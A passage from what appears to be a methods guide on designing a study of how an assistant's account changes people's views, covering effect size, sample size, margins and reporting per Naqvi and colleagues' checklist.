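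Finally, the researchers should commit to the smallest effect of interest and explain the choice. A developer might decide to rewrite the assistant's rules if the account changes at least 12.5% of people's views. The study would then need to recruit enough people to end with 417 per group at an error rate of 0.10. For a claim that approval survived, the plan needs to state the margins for both reversals and approval, and the alternative margins if the baseline differs from the one expected. Naqvi and colleagues' checklist also includes reporting the final number of people analysed and explaining any shortfall.
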